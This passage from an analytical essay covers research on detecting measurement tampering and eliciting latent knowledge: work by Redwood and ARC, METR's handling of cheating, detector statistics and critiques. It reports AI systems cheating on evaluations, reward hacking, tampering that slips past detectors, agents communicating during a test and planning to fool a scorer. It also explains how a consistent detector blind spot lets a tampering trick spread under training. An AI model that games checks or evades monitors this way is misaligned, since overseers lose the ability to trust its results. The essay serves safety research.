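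The researchers also warn that performance could fall to chance on real tasks, which will differ systematically from their artificial ones. They considered Llama the more capable of the two models, and its anomalies were harder to detect. This could mean that detection gets harder as AI improves, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### How far cheating can change a verdict

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on classifying results correctly. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

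The larger figure, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is about 24 times the smaller, about a day and a half. Someone deciding how closely to supervise the model would draw very different conclusions from the two. METR didn't consider its June figures robust, so neither is a reliable measure of the model's ability. But the gap still shows a problem with any evaluation that records only whether a result passed, because nobody would know that there was a choice to make about how to score cheating.

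Excluding the cheating doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a model cheats on a task, the evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. This is dangerous if the evaluation is meant to show what the model could do.

### What a good score means when fakes are rare

A detector can have a high score and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 good-looking episodes, of which 1% are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real successes:

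| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct, or about 8%, so an investigator would have to examine 12 flagged episodes for every fake she found. But if the developers discard every flagged episode, only 10 of the remaining 8,920 are fake. This lowers the share of fakes from 1% to about 0.11%, though it also removes a tenth of the honest successes.

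The same detector can therefore be useful for cleaning training data but exhausting for anyone who must investigate each alarm. It would be even worse as a trigger for shutting down a power plant, because 11 out of 12 shutdowns would be mistakes.

These invented figures are also better than the best vault result, an AUROC of 0.93. If the detector's scores for real and fake episodes follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of fakes with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965. At 0.93, catching 90% of fakes would mean wrongly flagging about 21% of real successes, and only about 4% of flags would be correct.

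Developers must also decide how suspicious an episode has to look before they discard it. Roger and colleagues chose this threshold for the vault without using the true labels. They fitted two bell curves to the detector's scores, treated one as the fakes and the other as the real successes, and set the threshold to miss about 5% of the fakes. This worked well for the best two probes, which missed 3.8% and 3.5%. But fakes made up at least a fifth of the positives in the vault data. If they made up only 1%, their curve might be too small to detect.

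A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it were equally good and independent, only one fake would remain among about 8,020 episodes. But independence would be an optimistic assumption, because Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for others. The scores of several detectors that relied on Mistral's or Llama's internal activity had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on how parts of the network affect the answer correlated less closely with these, at about 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve performance.

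### What happens when the AI trains against the detector

The 0.11% figure assumes that the AI doesn't respond to the detector. But in Redwood's plan, developers train the AI to get good results that the detector doesn't flag, so they reward it for the 10 missed fakes. The effect of that reward depends on why the detector missed them.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the successes. An honest attempt then earns a reward 45% of the time. Suppose also that tampering always produces good measurements and begins as 1% of attempts, and that each round of training makes a strategy more or less common in proportion to its average reward.

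If the detector misses a random 10% of tampering, tampering earns a reward only 10% of the time. It becomes much rarer each round and has practically disappeared after ten. But if the detector always catches nine-tenths of the tampering and always misses one particular trick, that trick earns a reward every time, more than twice as often as honest work. It grows from one in 1,000 attempts at the start to about three-quarters of all attempts after ten rounds.

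Both detectors catch 90% of tampering at the start, and a test on fixed data could give them the same score. Johnston and colleagues' detectors agree closely, which is some reason to worry about consistent blind spots, although it shows that they struggle with the same tasks, not that they miss the same individual cases. Developers can stop the trick from spreading if they notice it early and retrain the detector on it, and Redwood's argument about low-stakes failures depends on this. But the spread is hard to notice because each use of the trick looks like a success.

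Training can also leave the best probe with few examples of tampering to learn from. Those examples are episodes in which one measurement contradicts another, and an AI with a reason to avoid suspicion will produce few of them. Roger and colleagues expect this problem and suggest two remedies. People could create examples of partial tampering by hand, which may be possible even when complete tampering is too hard for them. Or developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper, perhaps in a safer environment, and use the examples it produces. But both kinds of examples might differ from what the original AI does when it is trying not to be caught.

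None of these experiments tested a detector against an AI that was learning to evade it. Redwood used fixed data, and Daniels and colleagues reused it. The quirky models had learned to follow a bad rule when certain names appeared, and were not rewarded for hiding it. The researchers also knew the trusted examples were clean because they had designed them that way. In practice, an AI may already have cheated in the data its developers trust.

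Roger and colleagues propose a more direct test. Developers would give an AI a task with measurements it could tamper with, train it by reinforcement learning with the detector in place, and then check how often it had actually done the task. They would need a task whose outcome they could verify in some other way, or they couldn't tell an AI that had stopped tampering from one that had learned to tamper undetected.

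## Whether the narrower goal is a good research bet

The experiments don't settle whether tampering detection deserves more effort, because poor early results can be a reason to work harder on a problem or to drop it. The answer depends on three judgements: whether the problem can be solved at all, whether it is easier than full elicitation, and whether a solution would be worth having given the harms it would miss. People often substitute one of these judgements for another. A researcher could accept that detection is much easier than full elicitation and still think both are hopeless. Another could expect a working detector within a few years but think it would prevent only the least important failures.

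### Why ARC started with the narrow problem

Christiano and colleagues would start with narrow elicitation whether or not people eventually need something more ambitious, and they advise most readers to focus on that reason for the work. Starting there fits their research method, which is a kind of game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an honest reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest one. The builder then revises the proposal, and they continue until the breaker runs out of counterexamples.

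The game works only if both players can tell when the breaker has won. They can if the reporter says the diamond is on the pedestal when it is actually in a robber's pack. But they might argue for weeks about whether a reporter had honestly explained a physical effect for which people have no concept. Trying the diamond first makes sense because a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on the physical effect. Christiano and colleagues can also test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

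This is a good argument for starting with narrow elicitation, but it applies less well to tampering detection. A reporter that can identify where the diamond is might later learn to answer harder questions. Mechanistic anomaly detection only compares the causes of a prediction with those in trusted cases, and doesn't answer questions about the robber's pack. Even if it worked, it might bring us no closer to full elicitation. Researchers who bet on a detector therefore have more reason to ask at the start whether a detector would be enough.

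Christiano and colleagues also expect the research to be useful even if it fails. They say that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to hold one of two hopes. Either AI systems trained to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly, or people can rely on weaker systems, whose work they can check in small steps, to find a better solution. If researchers knew exactly where elicitation fails, the first group would know what to measure and the second would know how far to trust its methods. Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who thought that AI systems would keep people ignorant of the most basic facts and that this wouldn't matter. In their example of such ignorance, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and nobody can tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone.

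### The structure Redwood hopes to exploit

The best guess of Redwood's researchers is that measurement tampering has the highest product of tractability and importance of any elicitation problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that full elicitation would be worth 100 units of safety and has a 5% chance of success, while tampering detection would be worth 40 units and has a 20% chance. The products are 5 and 8, so detection is the better bet. But if gaps in sensor coverage reduced detection's worth to 20 units, its product would fall to 4 and full elicitation would be the better bet. So showing that detection is easier isn't enough to justify choosing it. The researchers' claim also compares elicitation problems only with each other, and a different kind of safety work might have a higher product than any of them.

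In December 2023, Redwood's researchers defended the part of the claim about tractability by comparing tampering detection with a more general problem. Researchers at OpenAI had trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors. They hoped for "weak-to-strong generalization", in which the strong models learn to do the task well instead of copying their supervisors' mistakes.

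Redwood's researchers consider tampering detection a special case of this, in which the supervisor's measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports on whether a turbine is sound are wrong. If a tired inspector wrote them, the mistakes may have nothing in common, because he misread a gauge in one case and didn't recognise a new alloy in another. If the reports come from gauges that are accurate unless somebody interferes, then interference caused all 100 mistakes, and a detector only has to look for that.

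The two groups also rely on different features of the strong model. OpenAI's researchers found that training the model to be confident, as well as to match its supervisor's labels, sometimes made it more accurate. This might work if the truth is more prominent inside the model than its supervisor's opinions are. Redwood's researchers say the opinions seem very likely to be more prominent in a model that has learned from human writing, or from measurements that are often false. They put more hope in two signs of tampering. Failed attempts leave measurements that contradict each other, and successful ones have to imitate an agreement between sensors that a real outcome produces by itself. They knew of no particular reason these signs should disappear in an AI for which predicting the measurements is important. OpenAI's team had found no technique that reliably improved results, which Redwood's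 researchers took as some evidence that the general problem has no robust solution.

Detecting measurement tampering can't be harder than the general problem, because any method that solved the general problem would also detect tampering. It is unclear how much easier it is. Redwood's researchers admit that they haven't found a precise definition of measurement tampering that would tell them whether a given dataset has the structure they want to use. Their benchmark illustrates the difficulty, since their methods helped most on the vault and hardly at all on the unit tests, where the structure was weakest.

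A critic in the discussion that followed thought that detecting bad behaviour was less than 5% of the problem, and that the rest was making an AI that doesn't behave badly. If developers train an AI against a fixed standard of bad behaviour, it will learn to do whatever the standard leaves out, so the standard has to develop during training.

One of Redwood's researchers replied that it would. People would read a report on everything the AI did and what followed, rate it, and learn as they went. The detector would protect only the process that produces the report and the rating. He hoped that interfering with this process would look different enough inside the AI for a fixed technique to keep recognising it.

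Critics replied that if tampering was the AI's best strategy, its next best is probably something that has most of the same effects but falls outside people's definition of tampering. The AI would also have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and this alternative. The critics accepted that this matters little in modest settings, where expensive human oversight has a good chance of catching anything harmful. They were worried about work that people can't oversee. For such work, Redwood's case depends on an untested assumption about the internals of future models.

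### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

ARC would like to rely on even less structure, using only the fact that tampering and honest success are different mechanisms. This requires that some reasonably fast program can tell them apart. ARC's hardest known case is the Fermat test, which is passed by every prime number but also by rare composite numbers such as 561.

A modified test catches the impostors. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent to 280 still leaves 1, but halving it again to 140 leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic of remainders. If *n* is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

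In a 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano worries that training might find the Fermat test without finding the better one. There is no obvious way to get from one to the other automatically, and people had only the weaker test for many years. A model could then be good at producing numbers that pass the Fermat test, while nobody has a program that identifies the composite numbers among them.

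Searching makes this worse. Suppose someone searches for a multiple of 17, larger than 17 itself, that passes the Fermat test for every base. No such number is prime, so the search can return only composite numbers that pass the test, the smallest of which is 561. The vault's AI would be in the same position if none of its possible plans could stop a particular robber. Any plan that still showed a diamond on camera would have to fake the image.

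In such a case the predictor would, in a sense, not know whether the diamond was there, so it couldn't answer the question correctly even if it were honest. Christiano is reluctant to exclude this case from the problem of eliciting knowledge, because an AI that skilfully disempowers people without knowing it is doing so is still something to prevent, and because "knowledge" is too vague a word to justify the exclusion.

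He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. Such a claim would apply to every possible computation, with consequences for number theory and much else, and claims that broad are rarely true. He knew of no counterexample, but considered this weak evidence because nobody could say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct.

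A one-in-five chance may still be a reasonable bet, because most rival approaches would run into the same obstacle. If no efficient program can recognise tampering, rewarding a model for honest answers can't teach it to recognise tampering, and studying its internal workings won't reveal it. Having AI systems debate each other doesn't help if the best plans come from a predictor that can't detect tampering. In that case, however, the AI might be less useful rather than deceptive. Christiano also thought that such problems might remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems.

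His fallback options all rely on some further fact about tampering. One is to add so many sensors that faking them all would be harder than doing the task. People would need only enough evidence to judge whether a particular record could be the result of tampering, not sensors that reliably detect a robot rebellion, and they could reject anything that looked odd. This option scares him for two reasons. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a computer's files, robots that rebelled successfully could rewrite the files. People would also be living with powerful systems that would tamper if they could and were held back only because the defenders were physically stronger.

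People might instead make the sensors robust enough that nobody could fool them by accident, then look for signs that the AI was trying to fool them. Or they might define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, and check that their systems understand the world well enough for the definition to apply. With any of these, ARC would be relying on particular features of tampering, as Redwood already does. A counterexample to ARC's conjecture would therefore damage ARC's hope of a worst-case solution much more than Redwood's hope of a method that usually works.

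### ARC's forecasts and what followed

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that a year's work would bring them much closer to solving the problem, or at least show them why it was so difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would "qualitatively" change their picture.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon asked the public for proposals, and received 197 in early 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. It paid out $274,000, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

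One idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. In one example, a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. On his first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and a viewer notices nothing. An honest reporter gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since almost the same thing happened, whereas the human simulator, which reports what a viewer would believe, abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, a predictor might store information as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes what it describes. The honest reporter's answers would then jump more often than the simulator's.

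ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. This is mildly discouraging, because almost 200 outside proposals had not led to a method without a known counterexample.

Whether the 25% forecast of "major progress" within a year came true depends on how one counts the approach that ARC published in November 2022, which replaced the reporter with a test for abnormal causes. The approach changed ARC's picture of the problem and came within the year, but it didn't include an algorithm, so "major progress" seems generous. Even if it doesn't count, the forecast was still reasonable, since an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen. The 50% forecast remains open, because nobody has found a solution or shown that none exists. Christiano's later 20% estimate isn't a straightforward revision of the 50% forecast, since it concerns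 only one route to a solution.

David Matolcsi was much more pessimistic in 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he recalls that while he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most of its theoretical work assumed that developers already had a slow but reliable way of recognising catastrophes, and that ARC had not yet tried to form concrete plans for the general problem. He doubts that the assumption helps much, because he thinks researchers would still have to solve the general problem. His colleagues were less worried about false alarms. ARC drew attention to his posts on its website, describing them as an examination of "several obstacles that we face".

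The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to a goal on which it can measure progress. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as "outperforming random sampling" at understanding a network's outputs. The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it many times and count. ARC wants to calculate the answer from the network's internal structure instead, and to do at least as well for the same amount of computation. It calls the belief that this is possible the matching sampling principle.

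Sampling a model's behavior is a poor way to rule out rare catastrophes. If a model runs a million times without causing one, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. A model that acts a million times a day could still cause almost three catastrophes a day. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary test runs before then would reveal the problem, but examining its weights might. His team has tested methods for estimating such probabilities on language models with one to four layers, far smaller than any in commercial use.

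The Alignment Research Center still lists outperforming sampling as its current work. It has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives one reason the change may have been welcome. Eliciting latent knowledge made sense to the visitor as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

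ARC hasn't dropped the old goal altogether. In the overview that calls anomaly detection optional, an ARC researcher writes that ARC still hopes to flag deceptive alignment, where an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, which includes tampering. ARC's returning executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that finding explanations for what networks do, and using them to detect and address misalignment, is "an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on".

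ARC may have changed direction to build the tools it needs before it returns to tampering, since any test for normal causes requires a way to explain a network's behaviour. Or it may have moved to a neighbouring problem where it can make progress, as research groups often do when they can't solve the original one. *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 ARC made conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace its author had seen since 2022. So far that progress has been in estimating averages and rare events, and it doesn't yet show that anyone can detect tampering, such as a photograph shown in place of a diamond.

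### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that many alignment plans, including this one, miss the hard part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to a wide range of new domains but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't. The plan he criticises trains a reporter alongside the AI to reveal when the AI starts to contemplate deception, so that further training can remove the tendency. He warns that he is arguing with imaginary versions of other people and has probably misunderstood some of their proposals.

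He raises the problem that the AI's new abilities might not come from training. Human technology took off because knowledge accumulated in culture, while human genes hardly changed. If an AI improved in a similar way, developers might be unable to correct it quickly by adjusting its weights.

The reporter might also stop understanding the AI. Soares imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They learn to decode what an animal sees, and their tools keep working up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools are of little use for following its thoughts about topology. A reporter that kept up with such a change would have to be very capable itself, and people would need some way to keep it honest through the same sudden jump.

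Christiano replied that this was too vague to guide research. ARC does consider abilities that arise outside ordinary training. For example, an AI might search internally for policies that work well, or invent new algorithms that are themselves unsafe. He saw real problems there, but none that seemed fatal. An AI aligned up to that point would also want its new ways of thinking to stay aligned, and people could try to prepare it for that task as they would prepare future humans. ARC also assumes that developers have a good reporter before each small training step and asks how to find a good one after it, so the reporter is not a separate mind that has to decode an alien one.

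He compared the objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother with a known way of intercepting messages because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Another participant answered that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case a group that works only on concrete problems will never reach it. Christiano said that ARC would be interested in any argument for such a hidden difficulty, but that he hadn't yet seen a persuasive one.

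He is right that the post gives researchers little to work on, but ARC had already published a more specific version of the worry. Some prize entries proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first would be honest because its predictor was simple, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a fundamentally different method of prediction, which at first has very little influence on the result. An honest reporter would have to learn an entirely new translation at once, and it might be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. Soares's second problem can therefore arise without a sudden leap in ability, which challenges Christiano's picture of one small step at a time.

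A tampering detector would probably fail differently from a reporter. It doesn't have to translate the AI's new concepts, only to notice that the usual causes no longer explain a prediction. If the AI's way of thinking changed completely, the detector might flag everything the AI did. Its owners would at least know that something had changed, though they would have to stop using either the detector or the AI. Soares's first problem is more serious, because knowing how a network's weights produce its predictions may not help much in understanding an AI that has learned new methods from its own notes or from other AI systems. The roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate during OpenAI's test could pass on what they had discovered without any change to their weights.

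### Reading the model's reasoning instead

A rival bet is to read the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. A person or another AI can check it for plans to cheat. This requires no theory of explanations and works on systems already in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about how they might fool the scorer, so anyone who had read their reasoning in time would have learned more than any existing tampering detector could have revealed.

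The two bets rest on different assumptions about the AI. When a reader compared ARC's 2021 report with a project at Soares's institute that aimed to make models' thoughts visible, the reply was that ARC wanted a method that would work however alien the AI's thinking was, whereas the other project tried to make AI think more like people do. Reading a model's reasoning is the better bet as long as the model puts its important thinking in the text and writes it honestly, but developers can't count on either condition lasting. In September 2026, OpenAI said that reading written reasoning had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

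That makes a second method more valuable, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI tampers 100 times, people catch 80 cases by reading its reasoning, and a detector catches half of the rest. The detector adds 10 cases. If people later catch only 50 that way, the same detector adds 25, but the total still falls from 90 to 75.

OpenAI's statement is therefore a good reason to look for methods that examine a model's internal activity, but it isn't evidence that tampering detection works. Whatever makes written reasoning less informative might also make internal activity harder to interpret. Tampering detection may also depend on written reasoning, because Redwood's best detector needs examples of failed tampering, and these are easier to find when a model writes out its plans. Once models stop doing so, developers will have fewer examples, and the ones they find will be the least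 concealed.

### Results that would change minds

In his essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano writes that he would be meaningfully more optimistic if somebody found an automatic way to improve the Fermat primality test so that it catches the composite numbers that now pass it, without building in any facts about numbers. A pair of clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient program can tell apart would count against his conjecture. He would "really love" to have such an example, although he grants that a sufficiently odd one might interest only theorists.

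Redwood's test would be to train an AI with a detector in place and then check whether it had stopped tampering. If this worked on a range of tasks, and kept working as models became more capable, the evidence that tampering has useful structure would extend well beyond four datasets. If more capable models learned to tamper without the expected signs in their internal activity, Redwood's researchers would have the reason for doubt that they lacked in 2023.

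Matolcsi's largest complaint is that nobody knows what the algorithm would look like. Even a very slow algorithm that worked on a toy vault would answer this. It would also let him and his former colleagues settle their disagreement about false alarms by testing the detector on robbers with increasingly unusual drills and counting how often it raised an alarm.

Soares sets a higher standard. He would regard it as an enormous advance if developers could build a very capable AI that reliably pursued any one goal they chose, even just making diamonds. His objection concerns what happens after a jump in ability, so a detector that scores well on today's models shouldn't impress him. A more relevant experiment would be to fix a detector in advance, let the AI acquire new skills from tools, notes and other agents, and see whether the detector still worked. Christiano has asked for a concrete description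 of how an AI might think in a way that would defeat elicitation and that ARC's existing counterexamples don't cover.

None of these results would show whether the narrower goal is worth the effort. To find out, somebody would have to collect serious failures of real AI systems and count how many involved false measurements that looked good. If most of them resembled the attack on Hugging Face, where the records seem to have been largely accurate but nobody acted on them in time, even a practical, reliable detector would have directly prevented few of them.
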